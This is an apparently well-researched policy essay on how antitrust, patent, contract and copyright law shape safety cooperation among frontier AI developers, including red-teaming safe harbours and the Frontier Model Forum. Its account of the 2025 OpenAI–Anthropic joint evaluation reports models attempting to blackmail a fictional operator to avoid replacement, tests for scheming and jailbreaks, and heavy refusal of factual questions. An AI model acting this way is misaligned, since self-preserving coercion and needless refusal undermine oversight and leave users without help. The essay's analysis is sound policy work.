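The newer frontier developers file very few patents. IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* (2026), from a company that sells patent data, counts these US applications for 2025:

| Company | US applications on AI |
|---|---|
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | None found |

Elon Musk has said on television that "patents are for the weak". An IFI executive quoted in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) said some companies rely more on trade secrets because AI changes so fast.

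Few of these patents seem to cover safety, though nobody has a good count. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) found 28 patents and 164 research papers on these topics. Thirteen of the patents were about explaining AI decisions and only two were about security. The review is old and covers little work on dangerous capabilities. But companies publish a lot of safety research. Microsoft staff contributed to 326 articles between 2019 and 2024 and Amazon staff to 194, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*.

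Patents look like a much weaker barrier to cooperation than secrecy. No frontier developer appears to have sued another over a patent on a safety method, whereas xAI has sued OpenAI over trade secrets. A company would have trouble proving that a rival used its patented filter on private servers. It might also struggle to get a strong patent. Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions* explains that US courts do not protect an idea merely because it applies machine learning to new data.

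The barrier could grow, because Google and Microsoft have enough patents to obstruct other developers if they chose to, and a failing developer could sell its patents to a firm that makes its money from lawsuits. Such a firm would have no models of its own and no reason to stay on good terms with A and B.

### Pools, pledges and open licences

A patent pool collects patents from several owners and licenses them together. Suppose developer C needs both A's patented filter and B's patented method, which together are worth $5 million to C. If A and B each ask for $3 million, C buys neither. A pool that charged $4 million for both would leave all three better off.

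The result is different if C needs only one of the two. A and B would then compete for C's business, but a pool would let them fix the price. In 1998 the FTC challenged a pool between Summit and VISX, which made competing lasers for eye surgery and charged a $250 fee each time a doctor used one. A year earlier, the Justice Department took a much more favourable view of a pool for the video standard MPEG-2. An independent expert admitted only patents that the standard needed, everyone could get a licence on the same terms, and owners could still license their patents separately. A safety pool could follow the same rules.

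Making a patent pool royalty-free would not remove every antitrust concern. American carmakers shared their pollution-control patents without royalties, and the Justice Department still accused them of holding back innovation. An AI safety pool should therefore let members keep later improvements for themselves.

Pledges are simpler, because each company makes one alone. OpenAI says it will use its patents only "defensively", according to Axios' *Google dominates AI patent applications* (2025). The pledge has an exception for anyone whose activity harms OpenAI or its users, which a nervous rival could read broadly. The Open COVID Pledge of 2020 is a better model for safety. Under it, companies including Intel, Microsoft and Amazon let anyone use their pledged patents for free to fight the pandemic. A could make a similar promise for any use of its filter to block dangerous requests, and keep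 its rights over other uses.

A developer can release software under an open licence. The Apache 2.0 licence gives users permission under the contributors' patents as well as their copyrights, and withdraws the patent permission from anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent. The MIT licence does not mention patents. The UK AI Security Institute uses it for Inspect, its free software for testing models, which developers have adopted despite the lack of patent terms.

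### Terms of service and testing by rivals

A developer's contract with its customers can obstruct another developer more effectively than a patent can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict customers from using their services to develop competing models. They have a good commercial reason, since a rival could copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers.

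B can probably ask A's model a hundred questions about pathogens and count the dangerous answers without breaking such a rule. It is less clear whether B can use those answers to train a filter, since the filter will become part of a competing product. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, but promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The distinction is reasonable, but B would be safer with written permission than with a statement to the press. A could allow rivals to train safety filters on its model's answers, but nothing else.

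Contract terms also restrict independent researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms prohibited tests for most of the sensitive flaws. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A researcher who asks a model for bomb-making instructions to test it looks much like a criminal. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and losing an account can end a project even without a court case. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who choose milder tests to avoid trouble, or tell only close contacts what they found. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

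### The 2024 copyright decision

Researchers also worried about section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. An AI model runs on copyrighted software, so defeating its safeguards might violate the ban. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions to people who show that the ban is likely to interfere with lawful uses, according to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024).

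In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI, including biased or harmful answers. The NTIA, the government's adviser on communications policy, had supported such research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, agreed that the subject was important but found that companies' control of their platforms, not section 1201, caused researchers' difficulties. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help.

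Although the researchers lost, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the decision's reasoning because it clarified that common ways of testing AI do not violate section 1201. But the decision does not protect someone who breaks a company's terms of service, and a new technique could still raise the question of whether it violates section 1201. The next set of exemptions is due in 2027.

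### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for reporting flaws. They also ask for a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. So that companies don't have to guess who is a real researcher, they propose that universities or non-profits vouch for people, or that suspended researchers get a proper appeal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) separately calls for the US government to back such protection.

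Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI widened its legal promise in 2024 to include academic research on model safety, though it left the limits unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay selected outsiders to find ways past their safeguards. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs such programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI that any developer can adopt. It builds on the company's 2022 version for ordinary software, which many businesses use. A common text would save researchers from interpreting a different policy for each model, but only if the large developers adopt it.

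A safe harbour also needs limits, because a thief could claim to be testing security. Brundage and colleagues would protect people only if they report flaws responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive information, and would make them prove they met these conditions if a dispute arises. Companies could offer this protection by contract immediately, along with a promise not to retaliate against critics.

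Most of these proposals are designed for independent researchers, but B is a competitor with an obvious interest in A's technology. A would have to include rivals' safety staff explicitly and say what they may keep after a test. A should also check the secrecy terms in its contracts with paid testers. OpenAI's 2025 programme for biological risks required participants to keep their prompts and findings secret. If a tester under such a contract discovers that the same prompt gets past the safeguards on both A's model and B's, the tester can tell A but needs A's permission to warn B.

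## How legal risk changes what companies do

A could send B its shortened warning about the pathogen prompts and would probably win any lawsuit over it. A's lawyers may still advise against it, because defending a suit is expensive even for the winner, losing one can cost billions, and A gains little when B's model becomes safer. A may therefore stay silent for sound financial reasons, even if the public would gain far more from the warning than A would risk by sending it.

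### What an antitrust suit can cost

One argument for treble damages is that many cartels stay secret. If victims catch one cartel in three, trebling makes cartels pay, on average, for roughly the harm they do. This argument applies poorly to a safety exchange, especially one that the companies announce publicly.

Each member of an illegal agreement is also liable for the whole loss, including the losses of its partners' customers. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a construction company accused Texas Industries of fixing the price of concrete around New Orleans. Texas Industries wanted its alleged partners to pay part of any damages (known as contribution). The Supreme Court unanimously refused because Congress had not given antitrust defendants that right.

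The rule is hardest on the last company to settle. Suppose A, B and two other developers cause customers a loss of $1 billion, which is trebled to $3 billion. The other three settle for $50 million each. A court subtracts their $150 million from the trebled sum, so if A loses at trial it owes $2.85 billion, even if it took part in only one call. Defendants can agree to split a judgment, and often do once a case has begun, but A cannot force its rivals to agree. Without such an agreement, every defendant has a reason to settle early, even when the claim is weak.

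Defence costs also put pressure on companies. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court worried that these costs would push them to settle weak claims. ICLE describes rule-of-reason cases as slow, costly and often unpredictable, even when the challenged arrangement is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Defendants usually win rule-of-reason cases, which makes the outcomes more predictable. Michael Carrier, a law professor, studied 222 rule-of-reason decisions from 1999 to 2009 and found that courts dismissed about 97% of the cases because the plaintiff had not shown harm to competition. His count leaves out cases that companies paid to settle, so it understates what plaintiffs get. But it suggests that A should worry more about its own legal fees than about damages if it only shared technical warnings.

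A suit can also damage a company's reputation. Huamani reports that Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the subscribers in *Buist*, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. A company that cooperates on safety could therefore be accused of endangering the public.

### A worked example

Let *q* be the chance that someone sues over a particular exchange, *L* the cost of defending the suit, *w* the chance of losing it and *D* the plaintiffs' total loss. A pays *L* in every suit but pays damages only if it loses, so its expected cost is

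*q* × (*L* + 3*wD*).

Take some invented figures: *q* is 5%, *L* is $40 million, *w* is 10% and *D* is $1 billion. The expected cost is then

0.05 × ($40 million + 3 × 0.10 × $1,000 million) = $17 million.

Suppose the exchange is worth $5 million to A, because B may send back a useful warning, and $100 million to the public, because both models become safer. A cannot charge the public for that safety, so it compares $17 million with $5 million and stays silent.

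| What changes | *q* | *w* | Expected cost | Does A share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 10% | $17 million | No |
| Plaintiffs recover only their actual loss | 5% | 10% | $7 million | No |
| Damages stay trebled, but A owes only a quarter | 5% | 10% | $5.75 million | No |
| Damages stay trebled, but the law is clearer | 1% | 2% | $1 million | Yes |

The second row shows how the NCRPA's limit on damages could help a notified venture. The limit saves A $10 million, but A still has to pay for its defence, and with these figures A still stays silent. Clearer law helps more because it discourages people from suing, which saves A the legal costs as well as the damages. This ranking depends on the invented figures. If the exchange were worth $10 million to A, for example, single damages would be enough for A to share.

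Uncertainty about the legal risk can itself discourage sharing. No court has ruled on an exchange of AI safety warnings, so A's lawyers have to guess at *w*. If they can say only that it lies between 2% and 20%, the expected cost lies between $5 million and $32 million. Under the same law, a bold company might use the lower figure and share, while a cautious one would use the higher figure and refuse.

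The formula assumes that A would pay all the damages under joint liability, though in practice the other defendants would often pay something. It also assumes that A cares only about money. The leaders of these companies say they care about much more, and a developer with billions in revenue can afford to risk $17 million for a purpose it believes in.

### Why a company's lawyers say no

The person who decides whether to approve the warning may not be the one who believes in its purpose. If A's head lawyer approves it and subscribers sue, everyone at A will know who was responsible. But if B's model later helps someone make a pathogen, few people will ever connect that to the lawyer's refusal to approve a warning. The lawyer is also unlikely to be rewarded if a warning prevents an epidemic.

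Repeated exchanges make this worse. If the lawyer approves twenty exchanges a year, each with an independent 5% chance of leading to a lawsuit, the chance of at least one lawsuit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even if each exchange was a reasonable risk for the company, the lawyer will probably have to explain a lawsuit.

Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often give their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more. These employees know what happens inside the companies, but readers cannot tell how many spoke, which companies they worked for or which projects they had in mind. An engineer who is told that the lawyers objected may also not know their real reason. The article was written by people who had drafted a legislative proposal on the subject and advised the sponsors of the 2026 collaboration bill.

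The same article quotes a 2024 prediction by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, that without guidance or a safe harbour, company lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication" between ordinary employees. The prediction looks partly wrong. Within about a year, six companies had signed an agreement to share safety information, and two of them had tested each other's models. But company leaders had approved both projects, so the prediction may still hold for a researcher who just wants to call a counterpart at another company.

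### Distillation as a case study

The best public evidence of deterrence concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Many uses of distillation are legitimate, but American companies object to what they call adversarial distillation, in which foreign developers break the terms of service and collect a model's answers on an industrial scale. The resulting model gains much of the original's ability without its safeguards.

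Companies can catch this more easily by working together. Suppose A and B each investigate any group of accounts that asks more than a million questions a month. A foreign developer asks each company 600,000, so neither investigates. If A and B compared network addresses and payment details, they would see that a single customer was asking 1.2 million. They could also compare hashes of prompts, which are codes that show whether two prompts match without revealing the text.

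On June 4, 2026, Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee under oath that this kind of information was scattered among many companies. He said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter distillation at all because of existing antitrust concerns (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

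Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) had reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Both accounts can be true, because companies can look for copying together and still decide separately how to respond. ICLE, citing Bloomberg, adds that the companies were still unsure what they could legally share.

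The companies' lawyers had good reason to distinguish comparing signs of deception from agreeing to block the same customers. Comparing signs resembles the cement manufacturers' exchange of information about dishonest contractors, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1925. An agreement to block customers could be a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn under the per se rule. Just Security describes another option, in which companies would jointly limit the first release of a new model to trusted customers, and acknowledges that this could look like an output restriction. Distillers are also competitors that often charge less, so measures against them may raise prices.

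Distillation is a useful test because preventing it serves both safety and profit. A company might keep a good filter to itself to attract customers, but it has a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from copying its models. If stopping them were worth $200 million to A, an expected legal cost of $17 million would not keep it from talking to B. The silence Meserole described therefore suggests that the companies' lawyers saw a much larger risk. That silence is weak evidence about pathogen warnings, because both the legal risk and the commercial reward are far smaller there.

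Meserole knew first-hand what the Forum had discussed, but was speaking for an organisation whose members would benefit from looser rules. The testimony also covers only the Forum, and two companies could have talked privately. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, also asks for clear guidance on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. An antitrust exemption would not resolve that problem.

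Meserole's account of the damage is weaker than his account of the discussions. He said that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months, and that he did not think the growth of distillation was unrelated. Just Security restates this as a claim that distillation had helped narrow the lead. Distillation may well have helped, but foreign researchers also improved, and nobody has shown how much of the lead better cooperation would have preserved.

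### Requests for clearer law

Developers have been asking for antitrust guidance for years. Anthropic asked for it in a 2024 submission to the US government, which Felstead quotes, and has since said that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". It made the 2024 request well before the subscribers' lawsuit and before the companies began to talk publicly about slowing down together, so it did not invent the concern in response to either.

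However, a company can make a request with little effort, and any company would like less legal risk. The requests show that developers see antitrust law as a problem worth raising, but in them developers do not identify any project that a company abandoned because of it. Felstead argues that the perception of risk alone can deter a cautious company. This is plausible but difficult to disprove, since a company can say it perceives a risk whether or not it would otherwise have cooperated.

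Even some opponents of an exemption accept that the law has a deterrent effect. An antitrust expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce conceded that leaving the law alone "risks chilling procompetitive conduct", but saw little reason to add a special exception and preferred to rely on a standards organisation. This concession is stronger evidence than a developer's complaint because it runs against the expert's own position, but it is still an opinion about how companies behave.

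### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum has shown that rivals can share a lot of information under existing law. It started in July 2023 with instructions to build secure ways of exchanging safety information. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement, described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers.

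The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as prompts that get past safeguards;
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model; and
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

Under the information-sharing agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, companies may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a recipient can test its own model for a flaw or train the model to close a known safety gap, but it cannot use the information simply to make a better product.

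The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. They had also used the arrangement to develop test data and guidance for questions about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member developers.

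This is strong evidence that antitrust law allows some useful cooperation, but weaker evidence that the companies share enough. The Forum says the exchanges led to concrete improvements, but it doesn't report how many warnings were shared or how quickly they arrived, and it gives no examples that outsiders could check. A company could take part for years and still withhold its most important findings.

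The year of preparation suggests that legal caution slows cooperation, though antitrust was only part of the work. The Forum also had to protect the companies' intellectual property. It lists regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability as separate fears that can stop companies from sharing, so a company that joined with its antitrust problem solved may still share little. The Forum adds that companies would share less if joining an exchange triggered a duty to report to regulators.

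### The 2025 joint evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their findings that August.

Anthropic mostly placed OpenAI's models in simulated situations to see whether they would deceive or flatter people, help them do harm, or resist human control. It found that o3 generally behaved as well as or better than its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about weapons. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator who was about to replace them.

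OpenAI tested how well the Claude models followed the developer's instructions over a user's, resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get past their safeguards), and avoided false statements and scheming. The Claude models were good at putting the developer's instructions first, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more wrong.

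Neither company presented the results as an exact ranking, but each exposed weaknesses in its competitor's products and, in some cases, its own. The exercise shows that two close rivals could arrange serious testing without an exemption. It avoided most of the antitrust risk because neither company learned about a future product and customers could also read the findings.

That caution limited what the tests could achieve. OpenAI released GPT-5 earlier in August, so when the reports appeared, Anthropic had not tested OpenAI's newest model. The two companies would get more from testing models before release, when they could still fix any problems they found.

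Trade secrecy explains the companies' choice to test public models just as well as the antitrust fears that Felstead suspects. Developers give unreleased models to government institutes and independent evaluators, so early testing is technically possible. They are reluctant to give a rival the same access, which both antitrust lawyers and product managers would oppose. A record of the companies' negotiations might show which objection mattered, but neither company has published one.

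### Rivalry, distrust and convenient excuses

Some critics think the companies exaggerate their legal fears. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration has called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). But a company can want an exemption for selfish reasons and still fear being sued. Both criticisms also concern a broad exemption that would let companies slow development together. Such an exemption has much more obvious commercial value than permission to share a warning.

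Companies can use intellectual property as an excuse in the same way. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing in April that companies must not use it to justify withholding information that could help governments and the public reduce risks. Toner also favoured sharing threat information to defend against distillation.

Distrust is a simpler explanation than legal risk for some of the silence between companies. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in the same month that the two companies published their joint evaluation, and xAI sued OpenAI a month later. Distrust also makes the legal risk worse. Antitrust defendants have no right to contribution from one another, so a company has to consider whether its partner would settle cheaply and leave it to pay the rest of the damages.

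Most of what the companies do fits several explanations at once. They share prompts that defeat safeguards, for example, which is among the safest kinds of exchange legally and also costs them few customers. The more informative cases are those in which the law and the company's commercial interest pull in different directions:

| Form of cooperation | Commercial interest | Antitrust risk | What is publicly known |
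|---|---|---|---|
| Acting together against distillation | Strongly in favour | High | The Forum had not discussed it by June 2026 |
| Giving rivals a filter that attracts customers | Against | Fairly low | No clear example |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Mostly against | Moderate | The 2025 tests covered only public models |

The first row supports the view that antitrust law deters companies from cooperating, and the second that rivalry does, but neither explanation seems sufficient alone.

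Recent events suggest that companies sometimes go ahead despite legal risk. The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept planning a joint standards body in September 2026 even though they had no legal exemption. In December the White House said that six companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The government's involvement may have reassured the companies' lawyers, but the companies also had an interest in pleasing the White House.

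The lawsuits so far also suggest that the risk depends heavily on the kind of cooperation. Public talk of slowing down led to *Buist*, but nobody appears to have sued over the Forum's exchanges or the 2025 evaluation. A lawyer who used the same *q* for public talk of slowing down as for exchanges and evaluations would badly misjudge the risk of at least one of them.

### Measuring the deterrent

Nobody has systematically measured how much safety cooperation antitrust law prevents. ICLE points out that most of the harm would come from projects that companies narrow, delay or never begin, which leave little public trace. Counting lawsuits would not reveal this harm, because companies are not sued for cooperation they avoided.

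Changes in the law offer a rough test of how much legal risk affects cooperation. US agencies withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaborations in December 2024, which should have made lawyers more cautious. Yet the Forum's members signed their agreement three months later, and the joint evaluation followed that summer, which suggests that the guidelines were not decisive. But the Forum had been working on its agreement long before the withdrawal, and companies had more reason to cooperate because AI was becoming more dangerous. They might have done even more if the guidelines had stayed in place.

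A better study would compare similar warnings that carry different legal risks. In 2015, Congress gave legal protection to some sharing of information about cyber threats, but it did not do the same for biological threats. If companies share hacking prompts much sooner and in more detail than equally serious pathogen prompts, fear of antitrust law may be part of the reason. Researchers would have to account for other differences, since security teams were exchanging warnings about hackers long before chatbots existed.

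The most direct evidence would come from the companies' own records. A developer could track how many exchanges its safety staff proposed in a year, how many its lawyers approved, changed or refused, how long each review took and which laws the lawyers cited. An independent researcher could combine the figures from several developers and publish only the totals. The companies' lawyers might object to keeping these records too, because a plaintiff could demand them in court.

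## Cooperation under government guidance, review or orders

Neither the Justice Department nor the FTC can exempt A and B from antitrust law. Each agency can promise not to sue, but a subscriber or a state attorney general could still do so. AI companies have asked federal regulators and Congress for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, Law360 reports. Only Congress could grant one that broad. Officials can also make cooperation legally safer in other ways, from publishing general advice to ordering companies to act, though some of these protect companies much better than others.

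### The 2000 guidelines and the search for a replacement

From April 2000, companies could consult guidelines on how the two agencies judged collaborations between competitors. A lawyer could quickly compare a plan with the guidelines, without filing anything or waiting for an answer. The agencies also presumed that most collaborations were lawful if the members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. This presumption did not cover per se violations, and frontier developers would rarely have stayed within the limit, which was lower than the EU's 25%.

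The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. According to ITIF, the official reasons were that the guidelines had fallen behind court decisions and economic methods, relied partly on policy statements that the agencies had already withdrawn, and failed to address new technologies such as AI. But the withdrawal left AI developers with even less guidance. Melissa Holyoak, an FTC commissioner who dissented, objected that the agencies had acted "without providing any replacement guidance", as quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group.

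On February 23, 2026, under the Trump administration, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. According to Just Security, the research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center were among those who asked for guidance on AI security risks.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for safe harbours for both AI security and AI safety, including work on hallucinations, in which a model states falsehoods. That is too broad, because accuracy is one of the main things developers compete on.

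Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, proposed safe harbours with tighter limits. They would exclude agreements on price, output, wages or customers, and exchanges of sensitive information that the collaboration does not need. They would probably protect A's shortened warning about the pathogen prompts, but not a promise by A and B to wait until June.

New guidance could also settle disputes about projects already under way. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix software flaws. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes Madhavi Singh's argument that this coalition "risks violating Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act". The agencies could say whether they agree and which features of the project matter.

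The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they do not appear to have published a draft by early December. Their leaders may be reluctant to write guidelines that help AI companies slow down. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption to limit development. Guidance on sharing warnings has better prospects, because the White House promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, and they would find it difficult to do so without some assurance about antitrust.

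One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it when technology changes. That flexibility is also the main drawback for companies, since a developer that had designed a five-year research project around the 2000 guidelines would have lost them as soon as the agencies withdrew them. The same expert doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against harm to competition, given the Supreme Court's decision on the engineers' ban on competitive bidding. Officials can therefore explain why a technical warning does little harm to competition, but they would struggle to justify a pause that does a lot of harm.

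### The cybersecurity statement of 2014

The best precedent for an AI statement is the two agencies' April 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. The agencies had learned that some companies were reluctant to share information about hackers with competitors because lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The statement said that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing" (quoted by Just Security). It explained that the agencies would apply the rule of reason and that sharing such information can make networks safer, but it did not change the law.

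The statement is still in force, because the agencies expressly left it in place when they withdrew the 2000 guidelines. But its examples are items such as IP addresses and threat signatures, which are patterns that identify malicious software. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that this is too narrow for AI developers, who also need to share jailbreaks and signs that someone has planted harmful material in training data. A's lawyers could cite the statement with some confidence if A warned B about a prompt that makes models write malicious software, but only by analogy if A warned B about the pathogen prompts.

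An AI version could be short because most of the reasoning would be the same. The agencies could include a sample warning like A's shortened one, so a company's lawyer could quickly approve similar messages. However, the 2014 statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and enough uncertainty remained that Congress passed CISA twenty months later, in 2015.

### Business review letters and FTC advisory opinions

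A and B can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about their own plan. They describe the plan in writing and supply whatever documents the Department requests. The Department can then say that it does not intend to challenge the plan, say that it might, or decline to answer. It considers only conduct that has not begun, so A could not get a letter about a call it had already made.

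The FTC's advisory opinions work in much the same way. The commissioners answer questions that are new or of significant public interest, and their staff can answer others. The FTC will not normally advise on a plan that companies are already carrying out or conduct that officials are investigating.

Both agencies publish their answers. The Justice Department also normally publishes the request and the supporting documents, although companies can ask it to withhold material whose release would harm them. A and B could leave any dangerous prompts out of their request and still describe how they would exchange warnings.

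The Department approved a similar plan in October 2000, in a letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit organisation whose members include competing electricity companies. The institute wanted these companies to share good security practices and live information about attacks on their computers. It promised to limit the exchange to security and forbid discussion of prices, purchasing and plans for future products. The Department concluded that these limits should prevent harm to competition. In October 2014, it sent another letter clearing a platform on which companies could report attacks anonymously and share solutions.

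An AI exchange could copy the electricity companies' limits, but it would have more trouble following the limit on future products. Electricity companies can discuss a virus without revealing what they will sell next year, but a flaw in A's unreleased model is information about a future product. A and B should tell the Department about this problem, because a letter protects them only if they described the plan accurately.

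The main problem is delay. In 1992 the Department set a target of answering requests about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days of receiving all the information it needs. Just Security says that both agencies' procedures often take months. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a standards body, waited about four months for a letter on its patent rules.

That letter also shows how an assurance can weaken. The Department issued it in February 2015, but in September 2020, under different leadership, it sent the institute a supplement calling parts of the analysis outdated and saying that others had misread the letter as an endorsement. A business review letter states only what the Department intends on the day it signs. The Department says it has never prosecuted a company criminally for conduct that the company had fully disclosed in its request. That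 should reassure A's executives about prosecution, but it doesn't rule out civil suits that could cost A money. The FTC can also withdraw an opinion, but it promises not to act against a company for what the company did in good faith before the withdrawal, if the company stops promptly.

Neither kind of assurance binds private plaintiffs. In the invented example in which a safety exchange had an expected legal cost of $17 million, A faced a 5% chance of a suit. Suppose that one in five of those suits would have come from the federal government. A letter would remove them and lower the expected cost to

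0.04 × ($40 million + 3 × 0.10 × $1,000 million) = $13.6 million.

If the letter also persuaded judges, so that A's chance of losing fell from 10% to 5%, the cost would fall to $7.6 million. A would still stay silent, because the exchange was worth only $5 million to it. To change A's decision, the letter would also have to discourage private plaintiffs from suing. It might, since few lawyers want to sue over conduct that the government has publicly called harmless.

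Asking the Department about a pause could leave A and B worse off. The Department would probably decline or say that it might sue, and later plaintiffs could use the published answer as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The subscribers in *Buist* already treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence of this kind.

### The seven-day reviews of 2020

The agencies can respond much faster when they choose to. In a joint statement on March 24, 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Five medical suppliers, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, asked to coordinate deliveries of protective equipment with federal officials, and the Justice Department cleared the plan on April 4, in under a week.

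In July 2020 the US Department of Justice cleared a plan by six drug companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments. The companies wanted to know where there was spare capacity, information that competitors normally keep from one another. They agreed not to exchange prices.

The agencies could offer AI developers the same seven-day deadline, but they would need technical help, perhaps from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. Seven days would be too long for an urgent warning, so A and B would do better to request review of a standing exchange before they need it. The Frontier Model Forum could make one request for all its members. The pandemic letters probably would not help developers with a pause, because the projects they covered were meant to get more products to patients.

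### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Congress has already created one procedure that can protect competitors from private suits. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Under section 708, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies as follows:

1. The president, or an official with delegated authority, finds a possible direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it.
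2. The official consults the attorney general and the FTC's chair, and gets the attorney general's approval to begin talks with companies.
3. Companies and officials draft the agreement. A government official chairs the meetings and someone keeps a full transcript. The public can usually attend, but officials can close a meeting for reasons such as national security.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose.
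5. The government publishes the agreement, which lasts for up to five years unless officials renew it.

If a subscriber then sues A under federal antitrust law or a similar state law, A has a complete defence as long as it proves that it followed the rules and stayed within the agreement. A loses the defence if it acted to violate antitrust law. In an emergency, the section can also excuse a company that breaks a contract because of the agreement. This might help A if it had promised a business customer a model by March.

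The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 during the pandemic for an agreement on medical supplies. It held a public meeting about the proposed agreement in May 2020, and the agreement took effect on August 17. Three months is quick for a legal instrument this strong, but an AI agreement could take longer because officials would have to learn which risks justify it.

Section 708 does not expire, unlike most of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Officials could therefore still sponsor voluntary agreements if Congress let the temporary parts lapse. Those parts were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap budget law moved the date to December 11, according to the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production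 Starts* reports that the president signed the law in early September.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would renew the temporary parts of the Defense Production Act until 2031 and put more emphasis on public health in its definition of national defence. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The emphasis on public health could make it easier to argue that the Act covers a model that helps people make pathogens. The present definition already includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement about models that can attack power grids would be easier to justify.

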